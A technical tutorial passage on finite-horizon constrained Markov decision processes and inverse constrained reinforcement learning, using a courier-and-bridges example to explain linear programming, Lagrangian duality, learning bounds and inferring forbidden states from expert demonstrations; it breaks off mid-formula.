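# Finite-horizon constrained Markov decision processes as a model for learning safe behaviour from expert trajectories

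## The model: states, actions, rewards, a horizon and a constraint

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices in an environment that may respond partly at random. Each choice earns a reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also tracks a second quantity, called cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. In the finite-horizon version, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and then stops. CMDPs are a standard tool in safe reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error and must avoid doing harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the promising uses.

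Specifying the cost in such a model can be hard. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that earns reward for a short travel time. A human driver in a hurry still follows the traffic rules and takes care not to endanger passers-by, without being told to. A program that learns from travel time alone is not penalised for breaking those rules or endangering people. However, recordings of careful drivers contain information about the rules they followed, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer the constraint from such recordings.

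### The finite-horizon MDP

Anwar and colleagues write a finite-horizon MDP as a tuple (S, A, p, r, γ, T). An example is a courier who crosses a river twice a day, out and back, and each time chooses between a short bridge and a long one.

S is the set of states. A state includes everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next. The courier faces the same choice on either bank, so a single state, "at the river", is enough. A is the set of actions, here "short" and "long". The transition function p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Whichever bridge the courier takes, she is at the river again with probability 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

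The reward function r(s, a) gives 10 for crossing the short bridge and 6 for the long one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. The horizon T is the number of steps in an episode, which is 2 for the courier's day. The short bridge is old and wears a little with each crossing, so crossing it has a cost of 1, compared with 0 for the long bridge.

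A trajectory τ is the record of one episode, the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

With γ = 1 the courier's four possible days look like this:

| First crossing | Second crossing | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 20 | 2 |
| short | long | 16 | 1 |
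| long | short | 16 | 1 |
| long | long | 12 | 0 |

A policy π is a rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Anwar and colleagues let this rule depend only on the state, while *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) allows a different rule at each step. Because a policy or the environment may involve chance, we judge a policy by its expected return, J(π) = E[r(τ)], the average return over the trajectories it produces. A courier who tosses a fair coin before each crossing makes all four days equally likely, so her expected return is 16.

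Finding the policy with the highest J(π) is the forward problem. One could list every sequence of actions and compare them, but two bridges and 20 crossings already give more than a million sequences. Backward induction needs far less work because it starts at the end. Let Vₜ(s) be the most reward that an agent in state s can still expect from step t onwards. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. For every earlier step,

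Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. (Efroni and colleagues write the same recursion for costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum. The recursion counts the first reward in full, while the return above already multiplies it by γ. That constant factor does not change which policy is best.)

For the courier, V₂ is the larger of 10 and 6, so V₂ = 10. V₁ is the larger of 10 + 10 and 6 + 10, so she takes the short bridge both times and earns 20. With 20 crossings, the same method would need 40 such sums. The method works because the best way to continue from a given state at a given step doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so we can settle the later choices first. Efroni and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, an unconstrained finite-horizon MDP has an optimal policy that always picks a single action in each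 state at each step, so the agent doesn't need to randomise.

### What a fixed horizon changes

Much work on CMDPs assumes that the agent never stops. For example, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) sums rewards and costs over infinitely many steps, sets the discount factor γ strictly below 1 and considers only policies that stay the same over time. Without discounting, a reward of 10 at every step would add up to infinity. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward counted in full, it adds up to 100. Over T steps the sum is finite even without discounting, so γ may equal 1, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) allows.

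The discount factor γ matters more for costs than for rewards. When γ is 1, a budget of 1 allows one crossing of the old bridge. When γ is 0.9, a crossing counts as 0.9 on the way out and 0.81 on the way back. Discounting can make sense for money, but here it gives the return crossing less weight even though both crossings do the same damage.

With a finite horizon, the best action in a state may also depend on how many steps are left. The courier's problem is too simple to show this, so suppose she can sell her bicycle for 15 at any step instead of crossing, and cannot cross without it. Selling at the first step earns 15 in all. Crossing first by the short bridge and selling at the last step earns 25. She is in the same state at both steps, but she should cross at the first and sell at the last. A policy that doesn't depend on the step can earn at most 20. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated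 quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that applies MDPs, describes this effect in general terms. Even when rewards and transitions never change, the optimal policy can vary with time near the end of the episode, where little future reward is left to lose. The effect disappears over an infinite horizon.

One remedy is to include the remaining time, T − t, in the state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds it to what the agent observes, because otherwise two situations that differ only in the time left look identical. Anyone who studies recordings of an expert needs this information too. Without it, they would see the courier cross on one occasion and sell on another, in what looks like the same state, and might attribute the difference to carelessness.

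States that the agent cannot reach within T steps do not affect the problem. If a third bridge lies three steps upstream, a rule against using it makes no difference to a courier who has only two steps, and her recordings cannot contain evidence of it. Scobee and Sastry's method therefore considers only trajectories that fit within the planning horizon.

### Two ways to write a constraint

The standard form of a CMDP, which Anwar and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds two things to the MDP: a cost function c(s, a) and a budget α, which is zero or more. The total cost of a trajectory is c(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ), and the expected total cost of a policy is Jᶜ(π) = E[c(τ)]. The forward problem becomes

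maximise J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ α.

With a budget of 2, the courier can go on as before and earn 20. With a budget of 1, she can make only one short crossing and earn 16, and with a budget of 0 she can earn 12. For budgets in between, she has to choose between bridges at random to earn the most on average.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. The courier who tosses a coin before each crossing has an expected cost of 1 and so meets a budget of 1, but on one day in four she takes the short bridge twice and incurs a cost of 2. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) makes the general point that a strategy can keep its expected cost within budget and still have a heavy tail of runs above it.

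The constraint can also take stricter forms. Wachi and colleagues compare seven, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that every episode, with probability 1, stay within budget. The probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits. For the coin-tossing courier, the probability of using the short bridge at all is 3/4, and the expected number of uses is 1. The standard constraint, a budget on expected visits, therefore also caps the probability of a visit, though it may rule out policies that the probability limit would allow.

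Efroni and colleagues point out that backward induction may fail once there is a budget. Suppose the courier must keep to a total of 1 every day. Whether she may take the short bridge home depends on which bridge she took in the morning, but the state "at the river" does not record that. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a very similar case in a proof, where the budget is 1 and two histories reach the same state, one having used none of the budget and the other all of it. Tracking the budget exactly requires the state to include the amount used or the amount left. If the budget instead applies to the average, what the agent may do after a run of bad luck depends on how much it would have used after good luck. The usual solution is a linear programme over occupancy measures, which are the probabilities of being in each state and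 taking each action at each step.

Scobee and Sastry use the other, non-numerical kind of constraint, a set C of state-action pairs that the agent must never use. They enforce it by removing those actions from the ones available in each state. Their example is a general model of a car that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit may rule out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to exceed 4 m/s². Both the legal limit and the mechanical one become sets of forbidden pairs. Removing actions can leave a state with none available. Where transitions are deterministic, Scobee and Sastry then also forbid any action that leads to such a state, and repeat this until there are no more actions to remove.

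For the courier, C could contain only the pair ("at the river", short). She then takes the long bridge twice and earns 12, as she did with a budget of 0.

The agreement follows because a constraint set is a special case of a cost and a budget. In this case, every pair in C has a cost of 1, every other pair has a cost of 0, and the budget α is 0. The expected total cost is then the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent uses a forbidden pair at step t. No term can be negative, so the sum stays within the budget only if every term is 0, which means that the agent never uses a forbidden pair (as long as γ is above 0). Conversely, a non-negative cost with a budget of 0 is equivalent to a constraint set containing every pair whose cost is above 0.

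The argument depends on costs being non-negative. If the long bridge had a cost of −1, crossing each bridge once would give a total cost of 0, and the courier could use the short bridge without exceeding her budget. Wachi and colleagues restrict costs to the range from 0 to 1 and stress that their proofs require non-negative costs. When the budget is 0, the size of a positive cost doesn't matter, so a cost of 1,000 rules out the short bridge just as a cost of 1 does.

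Anwar and colleagues call a constraint hard when α is 0 and soft when α is above 0. Hard constraints are much easier to plan with, because backward induction works again on the actions that remain after the deletions. For the courier, backward induction gives V₂ = 6 and V₁ = 12. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, use "soft" differently, for a constraint whose violation carries a penalty. The agent tries to keep the sum of penalties small, but there is no set limit on violations.

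### The inverse problem

Suppose nobody has written down the cost, but someone has recorded the courier at work. The simplest approach is to copy her by training a program to predict her action in each state. This is called behaviour cloning, and it has two weaknesses.

The first is that errors can build up. A small mistake early in an episode takes the copy into states that the expert never visited, where it has less guidance. On the older analysis, the lost reward could grow with the square of the horizon T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, with a suitable training objective, the growth is only linear in T for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that, when actions are continuous and the controlled system is unstable, errors can grow exponentially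 with T, and that longer recordings do not help.

The second weakness matters more here: *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a copy carries over poorly to new conditions. If a program has learned only to take the long bridge, it has no basis for choosing another route when that bridge closes. It could at least plan one if it had learned why the courier avoided the short bridge.

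ICRL aims at that reason. In Anwar and colleagues' statement of the problem, three things are given:

- the nominal MDP, which is the model of the task with its reward but without the unknown cost
- a budget α
- a set D of trajectories from an expert whose policy is optimal under the true constraint

The task is to recover a cost function c such that the nominal MDP, with c and α added, has an optimal policy that generates the trajectories in D. Anwar and colleagues work with hard constraints, where α is 0 and the task is instead to recover the constraint set C.

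They illustrate the idea with a cartoon that also has two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion sits on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent that trains there takes the lower bridge and would not survive the real one. The evidence for the lion is that the expert accepts less reward than is available in the simulator. The same reasoning applies to the courier's recordings. If she takes the long bridge on both crossings every day, she earns 12 when she could earn 20 in the nominal MDP, and the difference of 8 needs an explanation.

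Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older problem, is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, usually with no constraint. Ng and Russell brought it to MDPs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. ICRL instead takes the reward as known and infers the constraint. Robotics papers often call ICRL inverse constraint learning, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast with IRL.

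Both problems have many solutions. The simplest example in IRL, which Scobee and Sastry mention, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any recording. The courier's two long crossings fit that reward, as well as any other that gives at least as much for the long bridge as for the short one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so more data would not solve the problem.

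ICRL assumes the reward is known, which rules out the empty answer, because a cost of zero predicts that the courier earns 20, and in the recordings she does not. The remaining problem is forbidding too much, since forbidding everything an expert did not do always explains her behaviour perfectly. If there were also a ferry that pays 4, the courier would never choose it while the long bridge is open, so the recordings would be identical whether only the short bridge was forbidden or both the short bridge and the ferry were.

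The ambiguity remains when the budget is above zero. Ignoring the ferry again, suppose the budget is 1 and the courier takes one bridge of each kind every day. A cost of 1 for the short bridge and 0 for the long one explains this, but so do costs of 0.75 and 0.25, or any other two non-negative costs that add up to 1, provided the short bridge has the larger cost.

The inferred constraint can also be too large for another reason. Suppose the only road to the short bridge is one-way, so anyone who takes the road has to cross the bridge. A careful courier will avoid both. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning generally recovers the set of all states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, not just the failure itself.

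Researchers cannot tell from the recordings which of these answers is right, so they add a preference of their own, most often for the smallest constraint that accounts for the behaviour. Liu and colleagues list this first among the common remedies. It would forbid the short bridge and allow the ferry, which seems reasonable. But the courier's recordings would look the same if the ferry were also unsafe, and the mistake would come to light only when the long bridge closed and the program boarded the ferry.

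## Solving a small constrained problem exactly

Every inverse method has to compute what an agent would do under a candidate constraint and compare that with the recordings. For the courier, we can compute this exactly. She earns 12 if she uses only the long bridge, and each short crossing adds 4 and has a cost of 1. A policy that makes n short crossings on average therefore earns an average of 12 + 4n at an expected cost of n. She should use her whole budget, up to 2, and the only difficulty is finding a policy that uses exactly that much.

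Whether one exists depends on the kind of policy we allow. The table gives the most she can earn on average, with γ = 1 here and below.

| Budget | Same bridge at every crossing | A fixed bridge for each crossing | Random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a budget of 1, she must take a different bridge each way to earn 16. A courier who must always use the same bridge would exceed the budget with the short one, so she takes the long one and earns 12. With a budget of 0.5, no fixed plan costs exactly 0.5, and the best one within budget is still two long crossings. But if she tosses a coin each morning, takes the short bridge out only on heads, and always comes home by the long one, her expected cost is 0.5 and her expected earnings are 14.

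Efroni and colleagues stress that a CMDP may have no optimal deterministic policy, and the courier with a budget of 0.5 is an example. Recordings would show her taking sometimes one bridge and sometimes the other from the same state at the same step, so the time left would not explain the difference, although it did when she sold her bicycle.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

For two crossings, we can find the best policy by inspection. For a general method, we need a better description of a policy than its choice probabilities. The chance of being in a given state at step 3 depends on products of the choice probabilities at steps 1 and 2, and such products are awkward to optimise.

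The occupancy measure avoids the products. It is a table of numbers qₜ(s, a), each the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The expected reward at step t is the sum of these probabilities times the rewards, and adding up the steps gives

J(π) = Σ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The expected cost Jᶜ(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in q.

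Not every table of non-negative numbers describes a possible policy. At step 1, the entries for a state must add up to the probability of starting there. At each later step they must satisfy

Σₐ qₜ(s, a) = Σ p(s | s′, a′) qₜ₋₁(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These are the flow conditions. The probability that leaves a state through its actions has to equal the probability that arrived from the step before.

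With a single state, the courier's flow conditions require only that her two probabilities at each step add up to 1. Now suppose that on half of all days the river floods before she goes home, whichever bridge she took on the way out. In a flood, the long crossing is so slow that its reward is only 1, while the reward for the short one is still 10. Step 2 now has two states, "flood" and "dry", and the entries for each must add up to ½ because each occurs on half of all days.

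The forward problem is now a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities:

maximise Σ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to Σ qₜ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ α, the starting and flow conditions, and qₜ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Efroni and colleagues take this form from Altman's 1999 book, as do Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*. The programme has one variable for each combination of step, state and action. The courier problem without floods needs four variables, and standard software solves programmes with many thousands.

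To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state and step:

πₜ(a | s) = qₜ(s, a) / Σ_b qₜ(s, b),

where b runs over the actions. If the total is zero, the formula gives no answer, but the agent never reaches that state at that step. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, who study long-run averages, simply fix some action in advance for such states.

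In the courier problem without floods, let x and y be the probabilities that she takes the short bridge on the way out and on the way home. The programme is to maximise 12 + 4(x + y) subject to x + y ≤ α, with x and y between 0 and 1. When α = 0.5, every point with x + y = 0.5 is optimal and earns 14. One such point is x = 0.5, y = 0, which is the morning coin toss. Another is x = y = 0.25, where the courier takes the short bridge with probability ¼ each time.

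Adding floods while keeping the same budget changes the best plan. A short crossing gains 9 over the long one in a flood, compared with 4 in dry conditions, so she should use the whole budget on floods. The solution has q₂(flood, short) = ½ and uses the long bridge everywhere else. Dividing by the flood state's total of ½ gives π₂(short | flood) = 1. She earns 6 on the way out and an average of 8 on the way home. The total is again 14, but she no longer needs to toss a coin.

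With a single budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) uses the fact that the permitted policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so it is enough to search its corners. With no floods and α = 0.5, the corners are the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) for x and y. In general, a corner has no more non-zero entries than equations that it satisfies non-trivially. There is one such equation for each state it reaches at each step, and one for the budget. Each of those states needs at least one non-zero entry, so at most one of them can have a second and require a random choice between actions.

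Backward induction on reward alone would send the courier over the short bridge both times, at a cost of 2. This is hard to fix because backward induction chooses the action in each state separately, and with a budget the right choice in one state depends on what she would do in others. Suppose she is about to go home in dry conditions with a budget of 0.5. She should take the long bridge because the flood days use up the budget, even though there is no flood today.

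El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, face the same difficulty with a different constraint. In their example, vehicles search a disaster area, with a cap on the probability that a vehicle is in certain regions at any step. Without the cap, the total reward splits into one term per state, so the best action can be chosen separately for each state. The cap links these choices, and it is not convex in the choice probabilities because of the products above. They compute a policy that respects the cap from any permitted starting distribution and guarantees a minimum reward, which may fall short of the best. If the starting distribution is known, the cap adds one linear inequality in q for each state and step.

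### Putting a price on cost

A second approach keeps backward induction and charges for cost instead of limiting it. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (Jᶜ(π) − α),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a), since the remaining term λα is a constant.

With the floods removed again and a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the courier's short bridge is worth 10 − λ. If λ is below 4, she takes it twice and incurs a cost of 2. If λ is above 4, she never takes it. If λ is exactly 4, both bridges are worth 6 and all policies tie, including those that exceed the budget. No value of λ forces her to choose a policy with an expected cost of 1 or 0.5. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, that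 fixing λ and solving the resulting MDP is usually not equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

But it sometimes is. With floods and a budget of 0.5, any price between 4 and 9 makes the short bridge worth taking only in a flood, which is the optimal policy.

Even where the price does not select a policy, it gives the right value. Let d(λ) be the largest L(π, λ) over all policies. A policy within budget has Jᶜ(π) − α ≤ 0, so the price can only add to its score, and d(λ) is at least as large as the best reward within budget. Every price gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one. For the courier with α = 0.5:

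| Price λ | Best response | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | short, short | 20 − 3 × 1.5 = 15.5 |
| 4 | any policy | 14 |
| 5 | long, long | 12 + 5 × 0.5 = 14.5 |

The lowest bound, 14, equals the reward she earns by randomising with a coin. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable reward, so here it is zero. If we allowed only deterministic policies, the bounds in the table would stay the same, but the best reward within budget would fall to 12, leaving a gap of 2.

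For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and a budget on expected cost, linear programming duality guarantees a zero duality gap if some policy meets the budget and all randomised policies are allowed. Most papers also assume Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly below the budget, which bounds the optimal multiplier λ. For example, the courier who uses only the long bridge earns 12 and has 0.5 of her budget to spare, so her score is 12 + 0.5λ. At the optimal λ no policy scores more than 14, so λ cannot exceed (14 − 12)/0.5 = 4. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and uses the general form of this bound, in which λ is at most the horizon T divided by the spare budget.

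A hard constraint can never satisfy Slater's condition, because with a budget of 0 and non-negative costs, no policy has a cost below the budget. The duality gap is still zero, but every Lagrange multiplier from 4 upwards gives the same dual value of 12, so the set of optimal multipliers has no upper bound. Deleting the forbidden actions avoids this problem.

### Average budgets and budgets for every run

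Compare three couriers, each with an average budget of 1:

- One tosses a coin before each crossing, so that, as before, a quarter of her days cost 2.
- One tosses a single coin in the morning to decide whether to take the short bridge out or home. Every day costs exactly 1.
- One tosses a single coin in the morning to decide whether to take the short bridge both ways or not at all. Half her days cost 2.

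All three couriers use each bridge half the time at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure, the same expected reward of 16 and the same expected cost of 1. An occupancy measure gives the probabilities for each step separately, without showing how the steps are correlated, so no constraint on it can distinguish them. The linear programme above therefore cannot guarantee anything about single days.

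If the state includes the remaining budget b, backward induction can keep every day within budget:

Vₜ(s, b) = max [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, b − c(s, a)) ],

where the maximum is over actions with c(s, a) ≤ b. If there are none, we set the value to minus infinity, which steers the earlier steps away from any action that might lead there.

With b = 1, the courier's second crossing is worth 10 if she still has the unit and 6 if she has spent it. Without floods, taking the short bridge on the way out earns 10 + 6 and taking the long one earns 6 + 10, so both give 16. If floods are possible and she spends the unit on the way out, her trip home is worth 1 in a flood and 6 otherwise, or 3.5 on average, so the day is worth 13.5. If she saves it, the day is still worth 16. The new state variable lets her plan for floods without exceeding the budget.

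The added variable makes the problem larger. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 5, each state needs six copies, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 5. If costs can take any value, there may be a huge number of possible remaining budgets, and one has to round. Rounding costs up ensures that the true total stays within the budget, but leaves some of the budget unused.

The strictest promise is that the agent never uses a forbidden pair at all. This is what the three promises are worth to the courier without floods, if the short bridge is the forbidden pair:

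| Promise | Budget 1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within budget | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Cost within budget on every run | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| No forbidden pair ever | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If every run must stay within a budget of 0.5, she can't take the short bridge. Tossing a coin to choose the route doesn't help, because any run that took the bridge would exceed the budget. She gives up 2 under this guarantee when the budget is 0.5, and nothing when it is 1.

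### When the agent has to learn the transitions

All of this assumes that the transitions are known. Suppose instead that the courier does not know how often the river floods and has to find out over K days, choosing a policy πₖ for each day k. She will probably exceed her budget on some days while she learns. Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways to add up the violations:

- the signed sum, Σₖ (Jᶜ(πₖ) − α)
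- the positive-part sum, Σₖ max(0, Jᶜ(πₖ) − α)

In the signed sum, a day under budget offsets a day over it. Regret, the reward lost compared with the optimal policy, is measured in the same two ways.

The difference matters because methods that adjust a multiplier such as λ tend to produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose there are no floods, so the courier has nothing to learn, and her budget is 1. λ starts at 3.8, and after each day it rises by half of any overspend or falls by half of any underspend. On the first day the short bridge is worth 6.2, so she takes it twice, overspends by 1, and λ rises to 4.3. On the second day she takes the long bridge twice, underspends by 1, and λ returns to 3.8, so the cycle repeats. After 100 days the signed sum is 0 and the positive-part sum is 50. Her rewards alternate between 20 and 12, so her signed regret is also 0. She has solved the problem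 on average, but she did not follow a policy that solves it on any single day. Müller and colleagues observe that the cancellations come from this oscillation and not from a loose proof.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds for both kinds of method. Their linear-programming algorithms plan each day with the most favourable model that fits the data so far, a principle called optimism. The positive-part sums of both violation and regret then grow no faster than the square root of K (ignoring logarithms), so the average violation per day shrinks towards zero. For their dual methods, which adjust a penalty for violating the constraints, they could bound only the signed sums. The dual methods are the practical ones, since the linear programmes take too much computation when there are many states. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a penalty-based method could achieve the stronger guarantee.

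Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier λ together. They add a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a term in λ² to the multiplier's. The courier's probability of taking the short bridge then falls smoothly as λ rises, passing through exactly ½ at λ = 4 instead of jumping there, so λ can settle. The added terms shift the solution slightly over budget, so their weight has to be small. The resulting bound on the positive-part sums grows as K to the power 0.93, only slightly slower than K. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, this bound is about 380,000, compared with 1,000 for one that grows as the square root of K.

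Later the same year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) settled the question in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, which achieved the square-root rate with a primal-dual method. Their Lagrange multiplier is zero while the current policy's estimated cost is within budget, and otherwise takes a fixed value high enough that no policy can gain by exceeding the budget. They update the policy with an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, so it can handle jumps in the multiplier. One drawback is that the user must supply the size of the spare budget in Slater's condition.

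Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reduce the violations with an algorithm that aims below the true budget at first and narrows this safety margin as data come in. Earlier work also used margins, but only so that episodes under the budget would cancel violations in the total. Zuo and colleagues make the margin shrink no faster than the errors it has to cover in each episode. This keeps total violation almost constant however long the learning goes on, but the bound on regret is larger.

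| Primal-dual method | Regret, positive parts | Violation, positive parts | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | K^0.5 | K^0.5 | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | K^0.83 | almost constant | yes |

The last column matters to anyone who plans to use the final policy from training. Tran and colleagues point out that a bound on the sums covers a policy drawn at random from all those tried during training, but does not directly cover the last one. They compare how many episodes different methods need before the final policy is within ε of the best reward and of the budget. The bound for Müller and colleagues' method grows as 1/ε¹⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by about 16,000. The bounds for Zuo and colleagues' method, and for Tran and colleagues' method when it reuses old data, grow as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies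 them by 64. The known lower limit grows as 1/ε², which would mean multiplying by only 4, so the best achievable rate is still unknown. Tran and colleagues' method also works when there are too many states to list, if a moderate number of known features describes them well.

Even the positive-part sum uses each policy's expected cost, so it does not limit the cost of single days.

Other work asks how many episodes an agent needs without tracking what happens along the way. Kalagarla and colleagues proved that the number of episodes with a policy more than ε from the optimum, in reward or in cost, is at most of order

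|S| |A| C² T² / ε²,

ignoring logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and C is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. The square of the horizon improved on the cube in earlier bounds. The factor C² is harmless if each action has few possible outcomes. If any of 100 states can follow, it is 10,000.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes that factor. Its algorithm needs on the order of |S| |A| T³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε. The power of T is higher than in Kalagarla and colleagues' bound because the transitions may differ from step to step, which gives T times as many probabilities to learn as when they stay the same. The bound matches the best possible one for MDPs with no constraint, so to this order a budget makes learning no harder if a small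 violation is acceptable.

If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, the bound rises to |S| |A| T⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the most budget that any policy can leave unspent. This is T²/ζ² times the bound for the looser requirement. For two crossings and a budget of 0.5, ζ is 0.5 and the factor is 16. For a budget of 0.05 it is 1,600, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches 0. The bound grows even though a hard constraint is the easiest kind to plan with, because it is for an agent that has to estimate how much of its budget a policy will use. An agent that knows which actions are forbidden can avoid them from the first day, however much it still has to learn about the river.

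These bounds hold for the worst possible problem, and a given problem may be easier. Jiang and Ye obtain a bound that grows only as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and extend it to finite horizons. Such bounds usually rely on a clear gap between the best policy and the next best. A CMDP has no such gap, because a slightly different coin gives a slightly worse policy, so Jiang and Ye measure the gap between corners of the polytope instead. For the courier with a budget of 0.5, the best corners earn 14 and the other one earns 12, so the gap is 2 however finely she can adjust her coin. However, their bound grows much faster with the number of states. Without constraints and over an infinite horizon, it contains the fourth power of |S|, while the best worst-case bounds contain only |S|.

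## A grid world and sixteen walkers: the most likely forbidden states

When an expert passes up a better route, something on that route may be forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, based a method for robots on this idea. They assume that the expert takes the best permitted route, and that the learner knows the reward, the dynamics, the start and the goal. Any route with a higher reward must then break a constraint the learner doesn't know about.

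Suppose a walker can cross a park by cutting across the lawn in 2 minutes, following the pond in 3 or going round the hedge in 4. Her reward is minus the number of minutes. A single recording shows her going round the hedge. By this reasoning, the lawn and pond routes each contain something forbidden.

Locating the forbidden state on the route is harder. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell a 1 if it is forbidden and a 0 if it is permitted. Every cell on a recorded route must be 0, and every better route must contain at least one 1. They then use an integer programme, a search over whole-number values, to look for an assignment that meets these conditions. If there are infinitely many better routes, the method samples them at random.

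A long better route carries little information, because any of its unrecorded cells could be the forbidden one. The method therefore also varies short pieces of a recorded route and keeps the rest fixed. If moving a single point gives a better route, the new point must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) forbidden sets are possible. The table shows how many remain.

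| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the recorded routes alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using better routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish between the last three sets. Two cells remain in doubt, and for every start and goal, any better route that passes through one also passes through the other. Demonstrations can therefore show only that at least one of the two is forbidden.

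They also proved, more generally, that we can be certain only about an outer shell of the forbidden area, one step thick. To be certain that a state is forbidden, we must know that every other state on some better route is permitted, so the forbidden state must be one step away from a permitted one. If a robot moves at most 1 foot per step and the obstacle is 5 feet across, the demonstrations can't prove anything about the middle 3 feet.

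The rule that every better route is forbidden holds only if the demonstrator is nearly perfect. Chou and colleagues can relax it by a fixed factor. If the walker may take up to 50% longer than necessary, her 4-minute walk shows only that no permitted route takes less than about 2.7 minutes. The lawn route must still contain something forbidden, but the pond route might be permitted. If she may take twice as long as necessary, the recording no longer shows that any route contains something forbidden.

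Scobee and Sastry also note that when several forbidden sets fit the data, Chou and colleagues let the user supply a function to rank them but do not say which function to use. Scobee and Sastry rank the sets by how probable each one makes the demonstrations.

### How likely is each route?

They need a model of an expert who usually does well but not always. They take it from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and add the constraint set C. The probability of a trajectory τ is

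P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if τ is permitted, and 0 if it is not.

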